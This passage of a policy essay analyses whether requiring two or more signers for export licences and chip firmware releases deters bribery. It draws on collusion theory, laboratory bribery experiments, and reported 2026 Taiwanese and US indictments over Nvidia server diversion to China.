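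A two-person rule has one advantage over this model, because an honest second signer stops the licence as well as exposing the first. But the scheme fails if the two can talk and agree to trust each other, and Kofman and Lawarrée accept that repeated dealings make collusion more likely. They consider it reasonable to assume no contact if the employer has a very large pool of supervisors, which a chipmaker with a dozen qualified firmware reviewers does not have.

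### A race to confess

Even after a successful bribe, either signer could confess and expose the other. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, studied one-off offences by groups in which the first member to confess gets the largest cut in punishment. In their numerical example, if two offenders both stay silent, the authorities catch them 20% of the time, so each one's expected penalty is a fifth of the full penalty. If one confesses, the chance of catching the other rises to 75%.

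The authorities could offer to cut the penalty to a fifth for the first person to confess and give the second no discount. Each then does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both rush to confess. Each has an even chance of being first, so the expected penalty is 60% of the full one, three times as much as without the offer. This should work well for chip signers, because one confession and an entry in the signing log would identify the other signer.

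If an engineer has $12 million to lose and could hide the bribe from the courts, tripling the expected penalty raises the smallest bribe they would accept from $2.4 million to $7.2 million. If the courts would also seize the bribe, an engineer who expected both signers to confess would have no reason to accept it. Leniency could therefore matter a great deal, but mainly if the authorities can recover the money.

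A smaller discount prompts confessions only if the signers distrust each other. If the first confessor still has to pay 30% of the penalty, two signers who trust each other do better by staying silent, which costs each of them an average of 20% of the penalty. If they distrust each other, both will confess and each can expect to pay 65%, slightly more than under the generous offer. A prosecutor who doesn't know whether the signers trust each other would be safer making the generous offer.

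Leniency for those who confess can also make bribes easier to enforce. Buccirossi and Spagnolo show that the parties to a one-off bribe may create evidence of it, such as a signed note, to use as a threat if the other side doesn't deliver. Suppose the buyer pays first and, if he stays silent, faces a 25% chance of a $1 million penalty, or $250,000 on average. If confessing cuts the penalty below $250,000, he can credibly threaten to report a signer who keeps the money and does nothing, which makes the bribe enforceable. A buyer in China who expects no penalty could make the same threat without any leniency, so the problem of who delivers first may deter bribes for chip signatures less than it deters bribes for ordinary official favours.

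Large rewards avoid this side effect, because they make it tempting to report even a deal that has gone to plan. In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo proposes giving the first cartel member who reports the fines collected from all the others, which in theory deters the offence completely. With the buyer out of reach, though, those fines would have to come from the other signer, so the reward might be little more than that person's savings.

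A simpler change would be to make confession safe. A bribed signer who could face several charges may not dare to confess to one offence if they could still be punished for the others. Spagnolo (2016) suggests a single office where people can report several offences at once and receive leniency for all of them.

### Two of two, two of three, or three of three

Organisations often keep a spare signer so that work can continue when one person is away. Dal Bó's main result shows why this can be risky. Suppose three neighbours vote by majority on whether to sell a shared green space to a developer, and all three oppose the sale. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if their vote is decisive. Each neighbour is then a penny better off voting yes, however the others vote. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer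 gets the land for at most three pennies.

The trick works under any majority rule short of unanimity. When everyone must agree, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer has to compensate each voter in full.

Dal Bó's neighbours care only about the outcome, whereas a signer risks prison for their own approval whether or not it was decisive. The paper also shows that capture is no longer free when members are personally penalised for voting the wrong way. If they care only about that penalty, the buyer has to compensate as many members as the rule requires. Signing logs therefore make bribery more expensive as well as helping investigators, because they show who approved what. But requiring any two of three signers still costs the buyer no more in bribes than requiring two of two, and it gives the buyer a second chance if one person refuses.

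The table applies the earlier model to four rules, assuming a prize of $560 million and a payment of $20 million for each approval the buyer uses. It shows the largest loss from exposure that the buyer could risk under each rule.

| Approvals required | If *q* is 10% | If *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | $60 million | $540 million |
| Both of two | $5 million | $173 million |
| Any two of three | $15 million | $520 million |
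| All three | $0.5 million | $71 million |

Adding a spare signer, so that any two of three can approve the licence, triples the limit at either value of *q*. A third compulsory signer cuts it by more than half when *q* is 50% and by nine-tenths when *q* is 10%. The figures for any two of three are somewhat too favourable to the buyer, because they assume that a signer who refuses stays silent if the other two agree.

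*A Capture Theory of Committees* argues that a committee should have enough members, each with a decisive vote, to make capture prohibitively expensive. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find that larger committees can be cheaper to capture, because each member accepts a small bribe believing that the proposal will pass anyway. The two results are compatible, since a member whose approval is compulsory knows the proposal can't pass without it. Landeo and Spier add that leniency for early confessors discourages larger groups more than smaller ones, which also favours a third compulsory signer.

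Secret voting, a common protection against vote buying, would do little here. It works by preventing the buyer from checking how each person voted, but when both signers must approve, a licence that works on the chip proves that both did.

### Random pairs, rotation and separate employers

If the signing system draws two approvers at random from a pool of ten, any particular pair has a 1 in 45 chance of receiving a given request. A buyer would have to bribe eight of the ten to have a better than even chance of success with a single request. If *q* is 10% and the approvers decide independently, the chance that at least eight would agree is below one in a million.

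This protection is strongest for firmware, because releases are rare and an unexplained second attempt would attract attention. Licence applications are easier to repeat. A buyer who had bribed two officials could submit 45 applications through different shell companies, with a 64% chance that at least one would reach the bribed pair. The regulator would need to treat rejected applications as possible evidence of fraud and look for links between them. Random pairing also fails if whoever submits a request can withdraw it after seeing who will review it.

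Tirole's argument about long relationships is a reason to rotate signers, and rotation helps most when licences need renewal. Suppose a buyer wants 50 weeks of licences and both signers change after 25. The buyer needs two corrupt pairs instead of one, and with *q* at 10% the chance of getting them falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The new signers can also examine what their predecessors approved. For a single firmware release, rotation helps only by keeping the signers from becoming close. Its drawbacks are that more people will have held signing authority and that newcomers may be worse at spotting a malicious change.

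Signers from separate organisations have fewer favours to exchange and less reason to trust each other. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that a committee is more expensive to bribe when its members are diverse and its decisions require a large majority. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but are assumed not to collude. But government officials and chipmakers' staff who work together for years could grow close, and an official may hope for a job at the chipmaker.

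The same paper warns that a manager who faces a heavier penalty will offer an auditor a larger bribe to hide the offence. Likewise, a buyer with more to lose from exposure may be more cautious about approaching signers, but would pay more to silence an auditor who discovered the licence afterwards.

Having the two approvers work for different employers suits licences better than firmware releases. A government official asked to approve a firmware release would probably have to rely on the engineer's word, unless the government employed its own specialists with access to the code.

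### When two people check less than one

Splitting a duty between two people can also make each of them less careful, because each assumes that the other has checked. Suppose one reviewer with sole responsibility would spot a malicious firmware change 60% of the time. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would spot it 84% of the time. If each relies on the other and spots only 35% of such changes, together they catch 58%, slightly fewer than the single reviewer. Three reviewers also do worse than the single reviewer if each spots fewer than about 26%.

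A buyer could exploit this by bribing one signer and letting the other approve the release unread. If *q* is 10% and the second reviewer misses 65% of malicious changes, the plan works 6.5% of the time. Bribing both works only 1% of the time, because the second signer is less likely to take a bribe than to miss the change. The one-bribe attempt pays as long as *K* is below about $38 million.

The remedy is to give each signer a separate duty. One could compare the release with the approved source code while the other independently rebuilds the firmware, and each could record their result before seeing the other's. The organisation could also slip harmless but faulty requests into the queue and record who approves them. This would measure how carefully people check. It would also give a bribed signer reason to worry that a colleague who usually approves everything might check this request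 closely in case it is a test.

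## What bribery experiments show about joint decisions

For a buyer who needs two signers, it matters a great deal how closely the second signer's decision follows the first's and whether a larger offer persuades people who refuse a smaller one. Economists have studied both questions in laboratory games, mostly with students playing for small sums. In some of these games, two officials who had to agree took more bribes than one official deciding alone, mainly because the two were allowed to talk to each other.

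### The basic bribery game

Most of the later experiments build on a game that Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, ran at the University of Bonn. A journal published the study in 2002. Participants played in fixed pairs, one as a firm and the other as a public official, although the instructions never mentioned firms, officials or bribes. Each of the 30 rounds went as follows:

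1. The firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the currency of the game. Any offer cost the firm a fee of 2 talers.
2. The official accepted or rejected the offer. An official who accepted received three times the amount, because the same sum usually means more to an official than to a company.
3. The official then made either an honest decision, which gave each player 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30.

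In two of the three versions, a corrupt decision also cost each of the 16 other people in the room 3 talers. In one of those two, every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance of discovery, in which case both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. The 108 participants earned about €17 on average for an hour and a half.

When there was no risk, officials made the corrupt decision in 65% of rounds, and the harm to others made no difference. With the risk, they did so in about 44% of rounds, and the average bribe fell by 35%. If both sides were purely selfish, the firm would never offer a bribe, because the official would keep it and decide honestly.

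That effect is large given how small the risk was. A pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds had an 8.6% chance of being caught, and a 9.4% gain in earnings would have offset that risk on average. Regular bribes of 6 talers would have raised both players' earnings by at least a third. Many participants therefore passed up bribes that were worth taking on average, which suggests that the reservation bribes estimated earlier are too low.

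The same participants underestimated how a small risk adds up. When Abbink and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance of being caught over many rounds, 24 of 27 guessed too low more often than too high. An official who approved a licence every week, with a 2% risk of discovery each time, would have a 64% chance of being caught within 50 weeks, but might guess a much lower figure. A regulator could easily correct this mistake by telling its staff the risk over a whole year.

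Individual officials also differed widely. Of the 18 who faced the risk, six made the corrupt decision in fewer than 10% of rounds and eight in at least 70%, although some of the six received hardly any offers. A buyer who could tell the two kinds of official apart would do much better than average.

Bribers do not seem to be good at predicting who will accept a bribe. *Conditional bribery* (2023) describes a bribery game with 5,582 participants across 18 nations. People offered more bribes to officials from countries where they expected acceptance, but the officials did not behave as expected, according to *Study finds biases about bribery in certain countries facilitate corruption* (2023). A buyer who chose signers by nationality might approach the wrong ones.

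### Two officials with a veto each

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested whether requiring two officials to agree reduces bribery. The 192 participants in Munich played ten rounds with the same partners and earned an average of €14.37. Nobody could be caught, but a corrupt decision cost the official a fixed 4 units (20 cents) and did 24 units of damage, either to other participants or to a donation for Doctors Without Borders.

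When two officials shared the decision, each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for one minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

| Who decided | Average bribe offered | Deals that ended corruptly | Deals both officials favoured at the first vote |
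|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 3.2 units | 25% | – |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 3.6 units | 47% | 24% |
| Two officials sharing the bribe | 4.2 units | 42% | 22% |

Two officials deciding together were more corrupt than one because, when their first votes differed, the honest official often gave way instead of blocking the deal. This happened in 73% of initial disagreements when each official received the full bribe, and in 53% when they shared it. If the first votes had been final, pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials.

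The messages suggest why. Of the 132 statements Schikora identified, 56% were about getting as much as possible from the briber, for instance by returning the favour now so that the briber would pay again next round. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, and somebody usually answered those with an argument about money.

In the experiment, bribers offered two officials who shared one bribe only about 30% more than they offered a single official, rather than double. By Schikora's statistical estimates, a bribe of 3 units succeeded 20% of the time with one official and 15% with two who shared it, while a bribe of 10 units succeeded 72% of the time with one and 90% with two. If real signers behaved the same way, a two-person rule would stop some small bribes but do little against large ones. It would therefore be poor protection for a licence worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which could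 justify a large bribe.

There is good reason to doubt that signers would behave like the Munich students. A signer who agreed to a colleague's corrupt proposal would risk prison, while the students risked nothing. The students could also expect up to nine more bribes, and much of their discussion was about keeping that income. A buyer of weekly licences could offer signers repeated bribes too, but a buyer of a single firmware release could not.

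Students in two other cities behaved much like those in Munich. Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found that groups in both China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, whether offering or taking bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups. The data file, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students from the universities of Kassel and Nankai. These groups had three members, who could also talk to each other.

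### What talking does

Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tried to isolate the effect of discussion, which the larger experiments leave open. The evidence is weak, because this was a student's seminar paper and its 177 participants received snacks instead of money. Every bribe needed the consent of two officials, and only their chance to talk varied. Participants had new partners in each of five rounds, and a successful bribe carried the same 0.3% risk as in Bonn.

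Without a chat, each official accepted 50% of bribes and both accepted 25%, the rate two independent decisions would produce. With 30 seconds of chat, each official accepted 52%, but both accepted 41%. Both also rejected the bribe more often, in 38% of cases instead of 25%. Talking mainly made the two officials agree more often, which benefits a buyer who needs both approvals.

With the chat, if one official accepted a bribe, the other also did about four times out of five. Suppose the same were true of two signers who each had a 10% chance of accepting $20 million to approve the $560 million deal considered earlier. Trying to bribe them would be profitable on average if exposure cost the buyer less than about $45 million, compared with $5 million if the signers decided independently. That probably overstates the danger, because half of the Passau students were willing to take a bribe anyway,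 so willing officials had fewer unwilling partners to persuade than these signers would.

Discussion helped the briber more in Munich than in Passau, perhaps because the Munich officials expected to meet the same briber again and could not be caught.

In the one experiment where joint decisions reduced bribery without any complication about intermediaries, the bribers made the joint decision. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two bribers, who could not communicate, to both approve a payment. The pairs paid fewer bribes than a single briber when the game was repeated, but not when it was played once. The result is more relevant to the buyer than to the signers. A large company where two executives must approve an unusual payment might be slower to offer a bribe, but a smuggler working alone needs no one else's approval.

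Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, did find that the four-eyes principle reduced corruption among officials, because bribers became less certain of success. The benefit disappeared once a go-between knew the lowest bribe an official would accept. The trade in smuggled chips already depends on brokers, and a former colleague of the signers who knew which of them had debts or a grudge could act as a go-between for a buyer.

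A signing system could copy the silent version of these games by having the two signers decide separately and sending any disagreement to an investigator instead of back to them. It could not stop the signers from talking at other times, which is another reason to choose people who work in different places.

### Changing the official

Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999, published in a journal in 2004) repeated the Bonn game with 54 new participants, but matched firms and officials at random in every round. This kept firms from building relationships with officials, who could not count on another bribe from the same firm. The average bribe was 44% lower than with fixed partners, and corrupt decisions fell by two-thirds.

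In Bühren (2020), *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries more often kept a stranger's bribe without returning the favour. German firms foresaw this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. But rotation also seems to reduce bribery when firms have no reason to fear being cheated. In the game reported in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, officials who took a bribe had to return the favour. Firms offered bribes as often with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer of them.

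In the experiments, the official changed every round, which is closer to drawing a signer at random for each request than to ordinary rotation. A civil servant who changes posts every few years still has plenty of time to get to know a briber. The results therefore support random selection more than ordinary rotation. The experiments also involved only one official at a time, so they don't show how quickly two newly paired signers would come to trust each other.

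### Lying together and betraying each other

Some experiments leave out the briber and test whether people lie more readily with a partner. In a 2015 study by Weisel and Shalvi, one person rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second person saw the report, rolled another die and reported the result. Both earned money if the reported numbers matched, and higher numbers paid more. Pairs reported a match in about 82% of rounds, when honest reporting would have produced about 17%. When one person rolled and reported both numbers, the rate was about 55%.

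Leib and colleagues later combined many such experiments, with almost 11,000 participants. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. Two signers who had bent one rule together might therefore find the next one easier to bend. This is a reason to investigate small irregularities in signing logs even when no money seems to be involved.

Partners in these games usually had no reason to cheat each other, but corrupt signers might. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) added that temptation. In the experiment, 378 students in Rome could take a small safe payment or join a partner in the die game. If the second player matched the first player's number, each earned that amount. If the second player reported exactly one less, they took both amounts and the first player got nothing. An honest pair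 would earn less on average than by taking the safe payment, so it made sense to join only with a partner who would lie to the experimenter but not cheat the first player.

Most chose to join, but many partnerships failed. When players could see what everyone in their group of six had reported in the previous round, 39% of pairs both reported a six, the best joint result. When players could see only their current partner's last report, 9% to 12% did. The second player betrayed the first in 31% of pairs when players could see the whole group's reports, and in 37% to 39% when they could see only their partner's.

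Participants who had reported higher numbers when rolling alone were also more likely to betray a partner. The colleague most willing to sell a signature may therefore be an unreliable accomplice. An office has no public record of who has been reliable, so a signer looking for an accomplice has to rely on friendship or guesswork. These results point in the opposite direction from the Munich ones. Discussion can help two officials collude when they will share the same bribe, but it helps less when one can gain by betraying the other, for example by confessing first.

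### Do larger sums buy more people?

Bigger bribes bought more favours in the Munich experiment, but the difference between a bribe of 3 units and one of 10 was worth only about a euro to a single official. Gratitude for a generous offer, or hope of another, may also explain part of the effect.

In experiments on lying, the effect of money depends on whether anybody could discover the lie. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) offered participants between $1 and $50 for reporting a particular result. Higher payments did not lead to more lying when participants reported the roll of a die, which they may have feared somebody could check. In another version, participants only had to say whether the roll matched a number they had thought of beforehand, so nobody could prove a lie, and higher payments increased lying.

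The two situations resemble those of two kinds of signer. An official who adds 10,000 chips with no sales record to a register leaves evidence that anyone can check. An engineer who "misses" a few malicious lines in a long firmware release is more like the person with a number in mind. On this evidence, a larger bribe would be more likely to tempt the engineer than the official.

Reviews of whether higher stakes increase dishonesty disagree less than they seem to, because one covers people acting alone and another covers people acting together. Andrighetto and colleagues note that a meta-analysis by Gerlach and colleagues suggests small differences in stakes do not affect dishonesty in the individual die game. Leib and colleagues found that people lied together more when they could gain more money. A partner may make it easier to justify taking the money, since somebody else benefits too.

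People are sometimes more honest when more money is at stake. Cohn and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money, but 51% of those containing about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried about $94, the share rose to 72% for the larger sum. Keeping more money probably felt more like stealing. Similarly, a signer who would approve a friend's odd request as a favour might be shocked to be offered $20 million for it. But the comparison is imperfect, because a bribe, unlike the money in a lost wallet, has no owner who will miss it.

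Even $94 is about 40,000 times smaller than the $4 million that an engineer might want for taking a one-in-four risk of arrest, and it cannot pay off a mortgage or let anyone retire. A larger bribe can also be worth offering even if it has little effect. In the earlier example, increasing the offer to each signer from $20 million to $100 million was worthwhile if it raised the chance of agreement from 10% to about 12%. None of these experiments can rule out an effect that small at sums that large.

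### From students to signers

Most differences between a student and a signer should make the signer harder to bribe. A signer has millions of dollars to lose, while the students could lose only an afternoon's earnings. Employers can also vet signers, which nobody did with the students. Leib and colleagues found that joint lying was more common among younger people, in laboratory rather than field studies, and when it harmed no third party.

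The neutral wording of the instructions is a smaller problem than it looks. *A corruption dilemma* (Ahloy, Gilland and Hamman, 2024) reviews experiments that used words such as "bribe" and "public official". In the Bonn game, this wording made no difference. In another game, fewer people offered bribes when the researchers both used such words and increased the harm to others, but neither change had this effect alone. A signer asked to unlock banned chips would know that doing so was a crime and could cause serious harm.

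Attitudes to bribery are consistent with this. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) compares nine countries and finds that people considered taking a bribe worse than offering one, and reporting one fairly acceptable. Americans were the least tolerant of taking bribes. However, participants gave up nothing by disapproving of bribery in a study, and somebody facing a real offer may feel differently.

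A buyer can weaken these safeguards by choosing whom to approach. The experiments assigned roles at random, but a real buyer could spend months looking for a signer with gambling debts. The official in the main bribery games also could not report the briber, so the games cannot be used to estimate how often an official would alert the authorities, which may be the buyer's greatest risk.

The acceptance rates of 25 to 50% should not be used as estimates for vetted signers. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, because they hold the kind of participant and the stakes roughly constant. The most relevant comparison is the effect of discussion, which would matter more among honest signers than among students. If each of two signers had a 1% chance of taking a bribe and they decided independently, both would agree once in 10,000 attempts. If a corrupt signer could persuade an honest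 colleague half the time, both would agree about once in 100. Vetting that lowered each signer's chance from 10% to 1% would make a joint bribe 100 times less likely if they decided independently, but only ten times less likely if one could persuade the other.

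## Insiders charged in the Nvidia server trade

No prosecutor has yet charged anyone with selling a chip licence, because no chip licences exist. The closest case involves people who could approve server sales. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two employees of the server maker Supermicro. Staff at both companies had to check large buyers before a sale could go ahead, a form of dual control. The prosecutors say 74 servers reached China despite these checks.

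No court has tested these allegations. Lee and Blanchard report in *Nine indicted over AI server exports* that eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and document forgery over the exports. The ninth faces charges over money allegedly taken from a distributor.

### The checks on a large order

Buyers of B300 servers must be on Nvidia's whitelist of approved customers and may not resell the servers, according to 王's report for Taiwan's Central News Agency, *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (2026). End-user documents state who will use the servers and where. For larger orders, staff from both Nvidia and Supermicro must also inspect the site in person, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026).

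PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) defines a larger order as more than eight servers, while 王 and The Next Web define it as eight or more. Under either definition, a buyer could stay below the threshold by splitting a purchase into smaller orders. Buying 130 servers would take 19 orders of seven or fewer, which might look odd from one customer but less so from several shell companies. Buyers could use the same method if a regulator required a second approval only for large chip licences.

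Flying Tiger Technology, the supposed user of the servers, placed one large order instead. The prosecutors' account runs as follows:

1. In February 2025 Flying Tiger took control of a company in Japan through which it could reroute shipments. It also got onto Nvidia's whitelist, and in July the planning of the exports began.
2. The order was for 130 servers, holding 1,040 B300s. The documents named a rented site in Taiwan belonging to Chief Telecom, a data-centre company. The site had too little rack space, electricity and network capacity for the order, as EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* reports.
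3. The Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, and one of the two Supermicro employees took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the site. They hid the fact that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there.
4. Chang e-mailed superiors at Nvidia that the inspection was complete and asked them to approve the order. Supermicro then agreed to the sale.
5. Supermicro delivered the servers in three phases. Fifty went to China through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the last 56, which were bound for a company in Japan.

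Prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" in the release of the chips. They also accuse the manager of hiding that Flying Tiger was short of funds and that the money came from a Chinese company. They want the five-year maximum sentence for Chang and three other defendants.

The false claim about the site should have been easy to check. At two kilowatts a chip, the servers would have needed about two megawatts, and an inspector could have compared that with the site's power supply. But asking the data-centre company might not have helped, because the allegations also involve people connected with it.

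### Who made money

Prosecutors say reselling the 74 servers brought in $21,205,531 in illicit gains, or about $286,600 a server and $36,000 a chip. This must be the profit rather than the sale price, since an American buyer paid around $500,000 for such a server. The per-chip figure is plausible because it lies between the markups of $11,000 in late 2025 and $56,000 in April 2026. At the same profit per server, all 130 servers would have earned $37 million.

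| Who | Alleged gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flying Tiger's head, surnamed Chen | $21.2 million from resales | 王 |
| Lin, a senior Supermicro salesperson who handled the order | A share of the proceeds, amount unpublished | 王 |
| Wang, a colleague of Lin's | A share of the proceeds, amount unpublished | 王 |
| Some Supermicro staff | Bonuses of tens of thousands of dollars | EconoTimes |
| Lin and two people outside Supermicro | More than NT$39.15 million (about $1.2 million) taken from the distributor Albatron | 王 |
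| Chang, the Nvidia manager | None reported | – |

It is unclear whether the $21.2 million is what Chen had before or after paying the others. The Albatron money is separate. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* describes false invoices that allegedly drained Albatron's assets. Two of the three people accused of this have confessed, and prosecutors have asked the court for leniency for both.

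Wang's alleged share in the table seems to have been payment for keeping quiet. During the second phase of deliveries, Wang hinted to Lin at knowing that the servers had gone to China, and Lin agreed to share the proceeds to avoid exposure. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, a second supervisor who discovers a false report also demands a bribe. A colleague who finds out about a corrupt approval therefore adds to its cost but may not stop it.

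The bonuses may have been ordinary rewards for a large sale, since EconoTimes calls them performance bonuses. In that case, Supermicro unknowingly paid its staff for completing the fraud.

None of the published accounts mentions a payment to Chang, and the charges do not show whether there was one. In Taiwan, an employee commits breach of trust by betraying a duty to their employer, for their own or someone else's benefit, and thereby causing a loss. A court could therefore convict Chang without finding that anyone had paid for the false report. The lack of a bribery charge does not rule out a bribe either, because Taiwan has no general law against bribing private employees and prosecutors tend to charge kickbacks as breach of trust.

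If the allegations are true, Chang may have had other reasons. The order was worth about $65 million at American prices, and someone who manages sales partners may want such an order to go through. Chang may also have been doing a customer a favour or been promised a later reward. Flying Tiger could have afforded a bribe. A senior security engineer might want $4 million to accept a one-in-four risk of arrest, and that is about a tenth of the profit Flying Tiger could expect on 130 servers.

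The reported bonuses are far below the reservation bribes estimated earlier. Someone who accepted $50,000 to risk a five-year sentence, valued here at $5 million, would have to think the chance of being caught was 1% or less, unless they also expected a share of the resale profits. Some people may never have made this calculation, or may have seen a false inspection report as a minor breach of company rules.

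### Colleagues who did not need a bribe

Prosecutors accuse only some of the people who checked the order. They allege that one insider at each company vouched for the site, which was enough to mislead the other inspectors and the superiors who gave the final approval. On this account, the buyer needed only one willing person in the right position at each company.

The odds that a bribe succeeds depend on how many inspectors the buyer must corrupt. Suppose that four people inspect a site and each independently has a 10% chance of accepting a bribe. If the buyer had to corrupt all four, the attempt would succeed one time in 10,000. If the buyer had to corrupt only the lead inspector from each company, and those two could deceive the others, it would succeed one time in 100. Adding more people who rely on the same visit would hardly change those odds.

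The Nvidia manager and the Supermicro salespeople allegedly colluded despite working for separate employers. That weakens the argument for drawing signers from two organisations, though perhaps only a little, because both sides had a professional interest in completing sales. A chipmaker's security engineer and a government licensing officer would have less in common.

A failed scheme in the United States suggests how much an insider is worth. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes three people who allegedly faked end-user certificates for buyers in Thailand. In October 2023 one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. A company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Nvidia told CRN that its due diligence had worked (*US Indicts Three In Second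 Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The three had forged papers, as in Keelung, but apparently nobody inside the seller or the chipmaker to vouch for them. Two cases cannot show how often such checks work, since the public hears only about schemes that are discovered.

The companies' own inspections did not uncover the Keelung scheme either. 三立新聞網 reports that Taiwan's coast guard found it while investigating a drug case. Supermicro says the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. Both accounts may be right if the company began helping after the investigation started. An accidental discovery does little to deter a signer who is weighing the chance of being caught.

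### What the companies said and changed

Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help resolve the allegations as quickly as possible. The prosecutors have not accused the company itself. In November, foreign media reported that Nvidia had privately approached Taiwanese officials about the case, but the Keelung prosecutors told 三立新聞網 they knew nothing about such an approach.

Supermicro promised to keep strengthening its export compliance programme. It said it was not a target of the investigation, according to SUN MEDIA's *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (2026). The company dismissed the employees involved, and its internal review found no wrongdoing by its current senior officers.

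Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist, which leaves fewer buyers to watch and fewer shell companies to choose from. The change would not have stopped an employee from vouching for a customer that was still on the list, as Flying Tiger was. In November, Nvidia began to require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence software, which addresses that problem better because it collects evidence from the chips themselves instead of relying on an employee's report.

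### A co-founder and $2.5 billion of servers

The American case against Supermicro insiders is much larger. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They also charged the broker Willy Sun and Steven Chang, a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office (not the Nvidia manager charged in Keelung).

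The scheme used a company in Southeast Asia as the apparent customer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw and Steven Chang allegedly told its executives what to order. A logistics firm then put the servers into unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not say that all of them went to China, but they do say that at least $510 million worth did within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

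Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew, so it put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Steven Chang allegedly got the holds removed and undermined the audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They were senior enough to overrule the compliance team, whereas the alleged insiders in Keelung had to persuade their superiors. A security module that needs two people's credentials would prevent a director from overriding an objection, but not from pressuring the person who made it.

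The defendants also allegedly deceived the auditors with thousands of non-working replica servers. Before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them. An auditor who only counts boxes and reads stickers can miss such a fraud. Switching on a random sample of the servers and verifying each chip's identity cryptographically would probably catch it.

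On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth person, the Chinese citizen Shuwei Shao, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) links the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers above 1,000. Prosecutors say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies develops components for missiles and radar.

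The new indictment may also affect estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as two separate sources of diverted chips. If some servers belong to both, its total may count them twice.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) notes. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The trial was due in November, but Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that it has moved to March 2027, after Supermicro received a subpoena that might matter to the defence. Steven Chang and Shao remain at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action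 by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and Liaw has left its board.

The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement. Huang told a Senate committee in early December that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who some US officials believe had connections with Chinese intelligence. Whether or not they are right, vetting of licence signers would have to cover close relationships as well as debts, because a foreign intelligence service might first approach a signer through a relationship rather than with money.

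### What senior insiders stood to gain

The Justice Department's account of the Supermicro case does not mention a bribe to Liaw or Steven Chang. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said the purpose was "to drive sales and generate revenues". At an illustrative gross margin of 10%, sales of $2.5 billion would earn a server maker $250 million in gross profit.

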